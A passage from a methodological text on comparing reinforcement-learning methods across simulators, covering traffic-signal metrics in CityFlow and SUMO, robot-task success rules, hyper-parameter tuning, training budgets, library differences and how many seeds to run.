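Mei and colleagues report the approximate delay in their results tables, but not the real delay. The two are closely related for a single car, which contributes $1 - v/v_{\max}$ each second. Its speeds add up to the length of its route, $L$, so its contributions over the whole trip add up to the travel time minus $L/v_{\max}$, which is exactly the real delay.

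Averaging makes approximate delay grow more slowly than real delay. A car can cross a 300 m road with a limit of 10 m/s in 30 seconds. If it also waits 30 seconds at a light, its average approximate delay is 30/60, or 0.5. If it waits 300 seconds, the average is 300/330, or 0.91. The real delay is ten times as long, but the approximate delay is less than twice as large.

Averaging over lanes with equal weight can reverse the ranking of two controllers. Suppose 20 cars use one lane and a single car uses another, and each lane gets a score where lower is better. Under controller X, the 20 cars move at half the speed limit and the single car stands still, so the lanes score 0.5 and 1. Under controller Y, the 20 cars stand still and the single car drives freely, so the lanes score 1 and 0. The average is 0.75 for X and 0.5 for Y, so Y looks better even though it stopped 20 cars.

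Something similar may have happened at the Cologne intersection in CityFlow. FRAP's travel time there is 16 seconds longer than IDQN's and its queue is more than twice as long, yet its approximate delay is slightly lower (0.309 against 0.312). MaxPressure, which does not learn, has a delay of 2.77, although the formula cannot give more than 1. That is about nine times IDQN's delay, but MaxPressure's travel time is only 8 seconds longer. The code probably sums delay over lanes for controllers that do not learn and averages it for those that do.

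### What counts as a delay or a queue

Papers define delay in different ways. *Optimizing Traffic Signal Control using High-Dimensional State Representation* (2024) defines it as actual minus expected travel time, like LibSignal's real delay. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control* (2022) uses the time a vehicle spends stopped, and *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) uses the time it spends below 0.1 m/s. A car that crosses the 300 m road at half speed without stopping has a delay of 30 seconds by the first definition and zero by the other two. *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023) adds up each vehicle's relative loss of speed over the whole network, so this delay also grows with the number of vehicles.

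Definitions of queue length vary as much. If 24 cars wait on the 12 lanes of an intersection, the queue is 24 by LibSignal's definition, which adds up the lanes, and 2 by that of *Optimizing Traffic Signal Control using High-Dimensional State Representation*, which averages over them. The result also depends on the speed below which a car counts as waiting, which is 0.1 m/s in CityFlow, according to its *Quick Start*. If a jam creeps forward at 0.5 m/s, CityFlow counts no cars as waiting, whereas a limit of 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) would include them all. The low limit favours controllers that switch often, because they keep their queues creeping forward.

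### Vehicles that never arrive

Average travel time is calculated from arrival times, but some vehicles haven't arrived when the simulation ends. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control* averages over completed trips only. SUMO does the same by default, since it writes a trip record only when a vehicle arrives. Suppose controller X gets 100 cars through in 100 seconds each, while controller Y gets 60 through in 50 seconds each and leaves 40 stuck for an average of 1,000 seconds. Y looks better over completed trips, with an average of 50 seconds against 100, but including the time the stuck cars have spent so far raises Y's average to 430 seconds.

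Counting only the time so far for unfinished trips has a smaller flaw. A car that enters 10 seconds before the end adds a 10-second trip to the average. City Brain Challenge, a 2021 competition, avoided this by adding the time the rest of the trip would take at free-flow speed. It also counted every vehicle that entered the network as "served", while LibSignal's throughput counts only those that finished their trips.

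Some vehicles cannot enter the network because the first road on their route is full. SUMO's advice for fair travel-time comparisons is to include unfinished vehicles and add the time each vehicle spent waiting to depart. Otherwise, a controller that jams the entrance improves its score by keeping vehicles out. CityFlow has a function that returns the average travel time, but its documentation doesn't give the rule for unfinished trips.

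### Three readings of one results table

Throughput cannot rank the learned methods on the four-by-four grid in CityFlow because they all let 1,473 vehicles through. Even a poor controller hardly lowers throughput. Fixed timing with 30-second phases has a travel time of 258 seconds, almost twice IDQN's, but still lets 1,465 vehicles through. In the journal version, the learned controller IPPO has a travel time of 545 seconds on this grid, almost four times IDQN's, but its throughput is only 2.4 per cent lower.

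We can use Little's law, a result from queueing theory, to check what the queue metric measures on the same grid. The law states that the average number of vehicles in a network equals the arrival rate times the average travel time. At 1,473 vehicles an hour, IDQN's 134 seconds implies about 55 vehicles on the road and fixed timing's 258 seconds implies 106, a difference of 51. The published queues are 0.25 and 3.39 vehicles, and their difference times 16 intersections is 50. The queue column must therefore be an average per intersection, although LibSignal defines the metric as a total over lanes.

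The next example, also from CityFlow, is a Cologne road with three intersections. MAPG's travel time is 67 seconds, compared with 92 for fixed timing, but MAPG let through only 1,204 vehicles, while most controllers let through about 2,790. If the 67 seconds covers only completed trips, it leaves out more than half of the traffic. If it covers all vehicles, the 1,600 or so that never finished spent only about 80 seconds each on the road, which is impossible unless nearly all of them entered in the last few minutes. The travel times do seem to include stuck vehicles, because SOTL let through 735 vehicles and has a travel time of 1,413 seconds. MAPG's travel time and vehicle count probably come from different runs. Mei and colleagues' journal article gives 51 seconds and 2,791 vehicles for MAPG.

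IDQN's throughput on the same road is 3,509, about 26 per cent more than any other controller's. All the controllers face the same list of vehicles, so the difference is almost certainly a counting error, such as a counter that the code did not reset between episodes. The difference also casts doubt on the travel time in the same row, 70 seconds, which is longer than MaxPressure's 57. In the journal version, IDQN has a throughput of 2,792 vehicles and a travel time of 50 seconds, which beats MaxPressure and is within half a second of the best.

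### Success and reward in robot tasks

Success rates have a ceiling, just as throughput does. The wall-flip policies that Jia and colleagues moved between engines still succeeded in every episode, although their movements became less accurate and their return fell by 4 to 6 per cent. A graded measure, such as joint error or the distance from an object to its goal, shows such differences and can also separate policies that all fail. The success rate should still be the main result, because a policy that carries a can to the edge of the basket but never lets go has a small distance error and fails the task.

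The success rule may depend on the simulator. Jia and colleagues count an episode as a success if it does not end early. In their walking task, an episode ends early in their version of MuJoCo if the robot tilts by more than 25 degrees or its base drops below 0.55 m. In MotrixSim the limits are 35 degrees and 0.5 m, so a 30-degree tilt would count as a failure only in MuJoCo.

Rewards differ even more. The penalty for deviating from the target height has a weight of 500 in MuJoCo and 120 in MotrixSim, and the MotrixSim reward has five additional terms. Jia and colleagues therefore score a policy moved to another simulator with the reward weights of the simulator it trained in.

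The shuttle run is another example of why the returns of two policies are not comparable. Each engine's shuttle-run policy had an average joint error of about 5.2 cm when tested in the engine where it was trained, but their returns were 45.8 and 32.6. Much of that gap probably comes from the reward formulas. Comparing the policies requires a physical quantity that is measured the same way in both engines.

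### The best policy or the return during learning

Suppose training passes through policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ and the learner collects returns $G_1, \dots, G_K$ along the way. There are two common ways to summarise the run:

$$\max_k J(\pi_k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k.$$

Performance can be measured by the expected return of the best policy found or by the average return during learning, and the two can differ widely. When Vandergrift and colleagues trained PPO for 50 million steps with 20 seeds, the average return rose and then collapsed, but a copy of the policy saved at its peak kept its high return. This result is good for someone who can use the saved copy, but bad for someone who needs a system that keeps learning while in use.

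The choice of metric depends on the purpose of the simulation. A city that will install a finished signal controller should look at the best policy, and a city whose controller will learn on the street should look at the return during learning. In an intermediate case, such as a factory robot that an engineer supervises while it learns, Vandergrift and colleagues consider it reasonable to count only the second half of learning.

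Learning curves also depend on which returns are plotted. Many papers pause learning at intervals and test the current policy without its exploratory actions. In Vandergrift and colleagues' runs with SAC on a simulated running robot and DQN on a small arcade game, these test scores were higher and smoother than the returns the agent collected while learning. The gap was modest, but it would be larger where one exploratory action can ruin an episode.

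Scoring an algorithm by its best policy can also be misleading. On the four-by-four grid, MAPG's best episode out of 2,000 was the sixth in CityFlow and the second in SUMO, so a best-policy score would measure a controller that had hardly begun to train.

Picking the best of many noisy scores also favours policies that scored well by chance. If 50 saved policies are equally good and each measured travel time has a standard error of 2 seconds, the best of them will look about 4.5 seconds better than it is. Many of the gaps between methods in the traffic studies are no larger than that. The researcher should therefore choose the policy in the training simulator, then score it again there on fresh episodes before moving it to the other simulator.

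### Averaging over tasks

Travel times on a large network are longer than on a small one, so a plain average mostly reflects the large network. Researchers often divide by a baseline first, which can change the winner. Here is a made-up example, with travel times in seconds:

| Method | Small network | Large network | Average time | Average improvement on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 1,200 | 640 | – |
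| A | 40 | 1,000 | 520 | 33% |
| B | 50 | 950 | 500 | 29% |

B has the shorter average time, but A has the larger average improvement, because its 10-second lead on the small network is a large share of 80 seconds.

The choice of baseline also changes the ranking in Mei and colleagues' journal results for CityFlow. Over the four networks in their main table, PressLight has an average travel time of 92.5 seconds and MPLight 93.2. MPLight has the larger average improvement on SOTL, 67.4 per cent to 66.5, but PressLight has the larger average improvement on MaxPressure, 12.3 per cent to 8.2. Traffic jams under SOTL on both Cologne networks, where travel times are about 1,000 seconds or more. PressLight's 10-second lead on the road with three intersections therefore amounts to only one percentage point of improvement on SOTL, while MPLight's lead of about the same size on the grid amounts to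 five.

With a geometric mean, the comparison doesn't depend on the baseline, because the baseline cancels when one method's mean is divided by the other's. By that measure, PressLight is about 4 per cent faster. However, the geometric mean gives a 10 per cent gain the same weight on a quiet junction as on a busy grid, which may not be what a city wants. Readers can choose their own weighting only if the paper also gives the result for every network.

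### One script for both simulators

Most of the discrepancies above come from counters and rules that differ between simulators or between controllers. For instance, SUMO has a built-in measure of lost time, which its *Statistic Output* defines relative to each driver's desired speed, but CityFlow's interface has no equivalent. It is safest to compute every metric from logged raw states with one shared script instead of using either simulator's totals.

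A traffic log must record each vehicle's lane, position and speed at every second, and its planned departure, entry and exit times. It must also include vehicles still waiting to enter, which CityFlow returns only on request. If the simulators use different time steps, the script should sample both logs at the same interval. A robot log must record joint angles and velocities, the positions and orientations of objects, actions and contact forces. The researcher can then apply the same success rule to both engines' logs, and later rescore episodes that a contact artifact spoiled.

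The script that computes the metric needs its own tests. At any point in the simulation, the vehicles that have arrived, those on the road and those waiting to enter must add up to the number due to depart by that time. Approximate delay must stay between 0 and 1. The script should also match travel times worked out by hand for a small hand-written log of three cars, one of which never arrives.

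## Tuning hyper-parameters and setting training budgets on each simulator

Even when both simulators use the same metric script, a score depends on the hyper-parameters used to train the algorithm. Researchers usually find these by trial and error in the simulator they work with and publish the best-scoring ones as defaults. Those defaults suit that simulator's reward sizes, traffic jams or contacts. If another team runs the method with its published defaults in a second simulator, they are comparing it with methods whose inventors tuned them for the second simulator.

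LibSignal's results may contain such a home advantage. Mei and colleagues took all hyper-parameters from the original implementations. Their survey lists PressLight, MPLight, FRAP and CoLight as CityFlow methods and IDQN as a SUMO method. Their results allow 14 comparisons of a CityFlow method with IDQN on a network that ran in both simulators. In 11 of them, the CityFlow method did better relative to IDQN in CityFlow than in SUMO. At one artificial intersection, for example, PressLight was 11 seconds faster than IDQN in CityFlow but 6 seconds slower in SUMO.

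This evidence is only suggestive, because every comparison uses the same IDQN runs and many of the differences are small. PressLight's advantage over IDQN can't come from a better-tuned learning rate, since LibSignal uses the same learning rate, discount factor and batch size for both. The advantage could instead come from PressLight's reward, which was also developed in CityFlow.

### Four ways to choose the settings

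Suppose two algorithms, A and B, each have three possible settings. The scores below are made up, and higher is better.

| Setting | A in CityFlow | A in SUMO | B in CityFlow | B in SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Suppose also that A's published default is setting 1 and B's is setting 2. Which algorithm wins then depends on how the researcher chooses the settings:

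| Tuning policy | CityFlow, A / B | SUMO, A / B | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published defaults | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.80 | how the method performs as downloaded |
| Tune in CityFlow, then transfer | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.70 | whether settings chosen in one simulator work in the other |
| Tune in each simulator, equal budgets | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.80 | how good each method gets for a given tuning effort |
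| Average over all settings | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.70 | what to expect from an untuned setting in this range |

Published defaults need no further tuning and are easy to repeat, but different inventors tuned them to different degrees. Using the same settings on every simulator doesn't remove the problem. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which the algorithm A2C, trained with identical settings on a simulated running robot, reached a return of 3,041 in MuJoCo and 2,107 in PyBullet. That gap could come from the physics, the reward formula or a learning rate that suits only one version.

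Tuning in one simulator and reusing the settings in another matches the situation of an engineer who can't tune on the real system. The result depends on which simulator the researcher tunes in, so the test should run in both directions. In the example, B wins in the receiving simulator either way. Real algorithms also differ in how well their settings transfer. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) took settings tuned on one mini-game of Agar.io, an online game about cells that eat each other, and tried them on others. PPO often collapsed with the transferred settings, while DQN's peak performance hardly changed. SAC sometimes did better with settings from another mini-game than with settings tuned on the mini-game being tested. The likely explanation is noise, since the budget allowed only three seeds per setting. A search without noise would have picked the better settings if it had tried them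 on that mini-game.

Tuning in each simulator removes the advantage a method gets from being tested where it was tuned, and is the best choice for a claim about which algorithm is better. But it takes a lot of compute time. In Mei and colleagues' tests, one IDQN training run at an artificial intersection took 41 minutes in CityFlow. In SUMO it took 62 minutes through the Libsumo interface and more than eight hours through the slower TraCI interface. Searching 50 settings with three seeds each would therefore take 103 hours in CityFlow, 154 hours with Libsumo and 1,262 hours with TraCI. A researcher short of time will be tempted to search less in SUMO, which would again favor methods tuned in CityFlow. Equal numbers of trials also favor methods with fewer hyper-parameters. DQN has 16 and its successor Rainbow has 25, so 50 trials cover much less of Rainbow's search space.

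Averaging scores over a range of settings requires no selection, so no algorithm is judged by its luckiest trial alone. But the average depends on the range: adding a learning rate at which algorithm A always fails would lower A's average without changing how well A works for anyone who tunes it. Each algorithm should get a range that its users would plausibly try, and the paper should show the whole distribution of scores.

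### Measuring hyper-parameter sensitivity

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's sensitivity as the gap between two tuned scores. One comes from tuning separately in each environment, and the other from the single setting that is best on average. To put environments on one scale, they first compute a normalised score,

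$$\Gamma(\omega,e,h) = \frac{R-L_e}{U_e-L_e},$$

where $R$ is the return that algorithm $\omega$ with setting $h$ collects during learning in environment $e$, averaged over seeds. $L_e$ and $U_e$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results in that environment. The sensitivity is then

$$\Phi(\omega) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h \Gamma(\omega,e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(\omega,e,h),$$

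where $E$ is the set of environments. The formula also works if $E$ contains the same task in two simulators. In the example above, algorithm A's best scores are 0.90 and 0.85, which average 0.875. Its best single setting is 2, with an average of 0.70, so its sensitivity is 0.175. For B, the two numbers are 0.80 and 0.775, and the sensitivity is 0.025. A is the better algorithm for someone who can tune in each simulator, and B is better for someone who needs one setting for both.

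Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that normalise some of its internal quantities, which is supposed to make tuning easier. They ran each algorithm with 625 combinations of four hyper-parameters on five simulated robots, using 200 seeds per combination on each robot, for a total of over 4.3 million training runs. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. All three variants that normalise the advantage (an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average) raised both the score and sensitivity.

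For two of these three variants, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score. Sensitivity is the tuned score minus the score of the best single setting, so the single-setting score must have fallen. These two variants therefore beat plain PPO with settings tuned for each robot but do worse than it when all five robots share one setting. A paper that reported only tuned scores would make both variants look like improvements.

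Because the measure does not show how many hyper-parameters cause the sensitivity, Adkins and colleagues also count the fewest that a user must tune per environment to reach 95 per cent of the fully tuned score. Some PPO variants hardly improved after three hyper-parameters were tuned, while others kept improving up to the fourth.

Both measures depend on the chosen environments, the normalisation and how finely the search covers each range. Adding easy environments, where every setting works, can make an algorithm look less sensitive. Using too few seeds can make it look more sensitive, because luck raises the best score in each environment more than the best average over several environments, which inflates $\Phi$. This effect is negligible with two hundred seeds but not with three.

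The later paper *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) examines an entire hyper-parameter search instead of only the best settings. It compares SAC with six variants on fourteen tasks, using about 27,000 training runs with sampled settings. Learning advantages instead of full action values did not make SAC more robust to its settings. Learning from multi-step stretches of stored experience improved scores, mostly on continuous-control tasks. The search covered a region around a setting tuned for the original SAC, with no prior tuning of the variants. This gave SAC an advantage, which makes the multi-step variant's improvement more convincing. The unsuccessful variants might do better in a different region.

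The most important hyper-parameter also depends on the environment. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) measures each hyper-parameter's importance by its rank correlation with the score. For ACT, a method that learns from recorded demonstrations, the learning rate mattered most overall across 57 control tasks, but the number of actions planned at once mattered more on five of them, including two with a simulated humanoid. On 54 Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. Rank correlation can miss an important hyper-parameter if its best value lies in the middle of the range, because the correlation can then be near zero.

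Castro draws on a 2024 study he co-wrote with Johan Obando-Ceron and others, which varied many hyper-parameters of algorithms that estimate action values. The algorithms' sensitivity to these settings and the resulting ranking differed widely between environments. He also cites a finding that replacing only DQN's original optimiser, the rule for updating the network's weights, with the newer Adam significantly improved its performance. Castro concludes that a single ranking averaged over many games means little, and recommends analysing each game separately. Similarly, a tuned ranking in CityFlow is weak evidence of the tuned ranking in SUMO, and finding the SUMO ranking requires tuning there too.

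Kong and colleagues studied how hyper-parameter settings transfer between physics engines. They trained four algorithms on four robot tasks in MuJoCo and tested the policies in PyBullet, and also did the reverse, with 100 sampled settings per algorithm, task and direction. They then estimated how much each hyper-parameter contributed to the drop in return. For PPO, higher learning rates went with smaller drops and higher discount factors with larger ones. However, a policy that has learned nothing scores badly in both engines and so shows almost no drop. Training lasted only 100,000 steps, a thirtieth of the length Adkins and colleagues used, so some settings that seem to transfer well may have produced policies that learned little. Researchers using this method should choose settings by their score in the second engine instead of by the size of the drop.

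### Training length decides rankings too

Learning curves can cross. Suppose that after $n$ episodes, a fast learner has a travel time of $50 + 100e^{-n/50}$ seconds and a slow learner has $45 + 100e^{-n/200}$. The fast learner leads by about 30 seconds after 200 episodes, but the curves cross at about episode 600, and the slow learner ends up 5 seconds ahead. If both algorithms need twice as many episodes in a second simulator, the curves cross there at about episode 1,200. Stopping training at episode 800 then gives opposite rankings in the two simulators, although the slow learner eventually wins in both.

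Mei and colleagues cut all runs at 200 episodes because most algorithms could converge by then. IPPO and MAPG were the exceptions, and their configuration files allow 2,000 episodes. On the Cologne road with three intersections, IPPO had its best result at episode 195 in SUMO, just before the cut, but at episode 1,977 in CityFlow. At the cut, its travel time in CityFlow was 57.2 seconds, behind MPLight (52.9), PressLight (53.4) and the non-learning MaxPressure (56.6), so an improvement of more than 0.6 seconds would have raised its rank. A late best episode doesn't prove steady improvement, though, because on a flat, noisy curve the best result can fall anywhere.

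The single Cologne intersection in SUMO is a clearer case. IPPO and MAPG both looked like complete failures when training was cut off, with travel times above 1,100 seconds, but IPPO's best episode was 346 and MAPG's was 1,992. A limit of 400 episodes would probably have separated the two, and even 2,000 may have been too few for MAPG. The cutoff may also have been too early for other algorithms. Mei and colleagues list the best episode for IDQN and PressLight on four networks in both simulators, and 14 of these 16 came after episode 130 out of 200.

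The same problem affects comparisons between different settings of a single algorithm. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, compares PPO's default settings in one library with three versions that each change one hyper-parameter, using 20 seeds per version. After 500,000 steps, the version with a different learning rate looked second best, judged by the upper end of its confidence interval. That version and the one with a different discount factor were still improving after 2.5 million steps.

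The best settings can also depend on the training budget, so settings tuned on short runs may not suit longer ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore searches for A2C's best batch size and learning rate separately at each budget. Atari papers have used budgets from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and Castro notes that the choice can change the ranking of algorithms. He suggests that the research question should determine the budget. Even for a method designed for little data, a longer test run is useful because it shows whether the method keeps improving.

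The unit of the budget also matters, because equal numbers of episodes give each algorithm the same amount of experience, while equal hours favour the faster simulator. At the speeds Mei and colleagues measured, IDQN completes only about 16 episodes in SUMO through TraCI in the time it needs for 200 in CityFlow. Hours are a reasonable unit for someone who wants the best policy by a deadline, but for comparing algorithms across simulators, the main result should use equal experience.

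### Parallel copies of the simulator

Vandergrift and colleagues tested PQN on Asterix, a game in the MinAtar collection, with its default 128 copies and then with one, for five million steps and 30 seeds. With one copy and no other change, PQN learned much more slowly and also performed worse. By default, each update uses 4,096 observations, 32 from each copy, but a single copy supplies only 32. They therefore also ran a version in which the single copy takes 4,096 steps before each update. This fixed the loss of performance but not the slow learning.

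Part of the slowdown comes from how their graph counts steps. It counts one step in every copy as a single step, so at any point on the horizontal axis, the 128 copies have supplied 128 times as much experience as one copy. That comparison is right for someone who cares about waiting time and can run copies for free, but it doesn't show that PQN learns less from each observation when it has only one copy.

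In modern algorithms, the number of simulator copies run in parallel is a hyper-parameter, and its best value depends on the simulator's speed. A physics engine on a graphics processor can advance thousands of robots at once, whereas each copy of a SUMO simulation typically needs its own processor core. If a researcher tunes an algorithm on both simulators for a fixed number of hours, the researcher will end up with many copies of the fast one and few of the slow one. The number of copies changes how much data goes into each update and how often the algorithm updates, so the researcher would be comparing two training procedures as well as two simulators. Vandergrift and colleagues suggest giving the versions of an algorithm separate names, such as PPO-v1 and PPO-MultiEnv.

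The simplest way to compare results across simulators is to use the same number of environment copies in both, set by what the slower one can run, and to count the total steps across all copies. A version with more copies in the faster simulator can be reported as an additional method.

### One algorithm name, several programs

Two implementations of PPO can perform very differently with the same settings. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares five libraries' versions of PPO on 56 Atari games, with five seeds each. Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15 per cent.

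The three stronger versions were about equally good overall but differed significantly in nine games. An environment default caused three of these differences. Baselines used the older Gym library, which allowed episodes longer than 108,000 frames, while the other two used Gymnasium, which stops at that limit. In Atlantis, Baselines scored 2.09 million with the long episodes and 0.85 million with the shorter limit, close to Stable Baselines3's 0.88 million. Hundal and colleagues did not find the cause in the other six games.

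They also used a different library to repeat an older study of the DDPG algorithm. That study had recommended a network size, a reward scale and a batch size for a running robot, but only the advice on batch size held up. The recommended network was no better than a smaller one, and the reward scale made no clear difference. Tuning advice can therefore depend on the library as well as the simulator.

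In *How Stable are Baselines*, Janssens (2025) tested whether PPO, SAC and TD3 rank in the same order across Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. On eight MuJoCo tasks, the ranking mostly held when all three libraries used the same settings. When each library used its own defaults, the ranking arguably changed in half of the experiments. Each result used five seeds, so some of these changes may be noise. Describing settings as "published defaults" is therefore incomplete without naming the library.

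Janssens also found settings that share a name or purpose but work differently across libraries. In TD3 and SAC, Stable Baselines3 counts the steps of every parallel copy of the simulator towards the training length, while CleanRL counts one step each time all the copies advance together. With eight copies and a limit of one million steps, CleanRL collects eight million steps of experience. TorchRL reverses the setting that controls how quickly a slow-moving copy of the network follows the main one, so 0.005 in another library corresponds to 0.995 in TorchRL. If a researcher enters 0.005 in TorchRL, the slow-moving network changes almost completely at every update.

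The safest approach is to run the same code in both simulators. If a method exists only in another library, a baseline algorithm that exists in both libraries can help measure the difference between them. If the two versions of the baseline get different results in the same simulator, the new method's lead may come partly from its library.

### A protocol

Before the first tuning run, the researcher should write down the following choices, illustrated here with a comparison of signal controllers in CityFlow and SUMO.

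| Declare | Example |
|---|---|
| Search space | learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 and discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, same ranges in both simulators |
| Tuning budget | 50 random settings per method and simulator |
| Training length | 400 episodes, with results also at 100 and 200 |
| Parallel copies | one in each simulator |
| Selection metric | average travel time including unfinished trips, over the last 20 episodes |
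| Selection seeds and traffic | seeds 1 to 3, on vehicle lists reserved for tuning |
| Evaluation seeds and traffic | seeds 101 to 120, on vehicle lists that no tuning run has used |
| Code | library, version and the value of every setting, including defaults |

Separate evaluation seeds matter because the best setting in a search scores well partly by luck, as does the best of many saved policies. Larger searches increase this bias. If each measured travel time has a standard error of 2 seconds, a method that tries 100 equally good settings instead of 10 will appear about 2 seconds faster by luck alone. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes the bias. The number of evaluation seeds needed to rank methods depends on how much results vary between seeds.

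When several settings are nearly tied, the scaling-law study's approach is more stable than picking one winner. It repeatedly resamples the runs, records the best batch size and learning rate each time, and averages them. The researcher should also check where the best setting falls in the search range. Patterson and colleagues show a sensitivity curve that may have missed the best performance because it covered the wrong range. If the best learning rate in SUMO is the largest one tried, while the best in CityFlow is in the middle of the range, the method is probably undertuned in SUMO. The researcher should then widen the range for all methods in both simulators.

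If a study tries the same 50 settings in each simulator and saves every score, it can work out the results of the other tuning policies without further search. Those runs give the best score in each simulator, the SUMO score of the setting that did best in CityFlow, the best single setting for both simulators, and the sensitivity $\Phi$. Only the winning settings need retraining with the evaluation seeds.

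## Planning the runs and testing whether a ranking holds across simulators

After choosing the hyper-parameters, the researcher trains each method again with the evaluation seeds and compares the scores. The ranking may change between two simulators because of the seeds alone, so the researcher has to plan enough runs to distinguish the effect of the simulator from variation between seeds.

### Filling in the cross-evaluation table

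*PolySim* (2025), a project on controlling humanoid robots, includes a recent cross-evaluation table. The policies had to imitate recorded motions, and these are some of their success rates in per cent:

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100.0 | 32.1 |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3 | 95.7 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both come from Nvidia and use PhysX, yet policies trained in either one mostly failed in the other. Policies trained in Genesis, an unrelated simulator, did much better in Isaac Sim than policies trained in Isaac Gym did. If each row came from a single training run, another seed might change that comparison, so each row needs several runs with different seeds.

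Comparing two algorithms across two simulators requires one such table per algorithm. That makes eight cells but only four groups of training runs, because every policy can be tested in both simulators. Testing the same policy in both also removes much of the variation between training runs from the comparison. Suppose five policies trained in CityFlow have travel times of 48, 50, 52, 54 and 56 seconds there, and take 5, 7, 6, 6 and 6 seconds longer in SUMO. The standard deviation is 3.2 seconds for the CityFlow travel times but only 0.7 seconds for the slowdowns, so five policies are enough to measure the slowdown well. Retraining in each simulator doesn't remove this variation, because the two cells then contain results from different policies.

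Reference controllers belong in every column too, because the luck of training cannot affect their scores.

### What counts as a run

A run is one complete training of an algorithm from its own seed, which ends in one score. Ten thousand test episodes of a single policy are still one run. If the researcher trains $n$ policies and tests each on $m$ episodes, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{n\,m},$$

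where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between policies and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ that between episodes of one policy. Take a task with an average success rate of 80 per cent, where policies differ by 10 points and single episodes by 40. Five policies with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 4.8 points. With 1,000 episodes each, the error only falls to 4.5, but ten policies with 50 episodes each bring it down to 3.6.

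Jia and colleagues, for example, moved a shuttle-run policy from MotrixSim to their version of MuJoCo. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, for its true success rate was 96 to 100 per cent before the move and 85 to 96 per cent after it. This policy almost certainly got worse, but it was the only one they trained in MotrixSim for this task, and a policy trained with another seed might not have.

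Test episodes only help if they differ, so a traffic policy needs to be tested on several vehicle lists. The score also depends on when training stops. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the score of a single DQN run typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 of its 501 checkpoints. Averaging the scores of the last several checkpoints gives a steadier result than the final checkpoint alone.

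*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that rerunning a program with the same seed may not give the same result, because calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly even when the random numbers are the same. Researchers should therefore save the trained policies as well as the seeds.

### How much training runs differ

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on a simulated running robot with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. That p-value is probably too small, because the test covered the whole of training and neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent. Still, anyone who saw only the two curves would have concluded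 that one algorithm was better. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the deep reinforcement-learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and proposes calculating the number in advance.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Most papers on that benchmark had used three or five runs. The larger experiment suggested that DER may be better than OTR, although the published scores had ranked OTR higher.

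In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about a third of the score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. Many were lopsided, and some had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30 per cent of PPO runs failed. At that rate, a study with three runs has a 34 per cent chance of having no failures, and a study with ten runs has a 3 per cent chance.

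Newer algorithms vary less from run to run, but the variation remains large. Tanaka and Mahmood measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of runs, as a share of the possible score range, on 21 tasks that every algorithm could learn to some extent. The gap averaged 29 per cent for PPO, 20 for SAC and 12 for TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model. They used one set of hyper-parameters per algorithm and no parallel simulator copies, so results may vary less in other set-ups.

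Moving policies between simulators can make their scores vary more. Of the 100 DQN policies that Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro moved from ODE's cart-pole to Gym's, around half reached the top score of about 200, and the average across all 100 was 117. A researcher who had trained only three would have had about a one-in-eight chance of seeing all three reach the top score, and the same chance of seeing none reach it.

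### Intervals and the interquartile mean

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval. For $n$ runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives

$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier that is large for small samples because $s$ is then itself a poor estimate. The half-width is 2.5 standard deviations with three runs, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with twenty.

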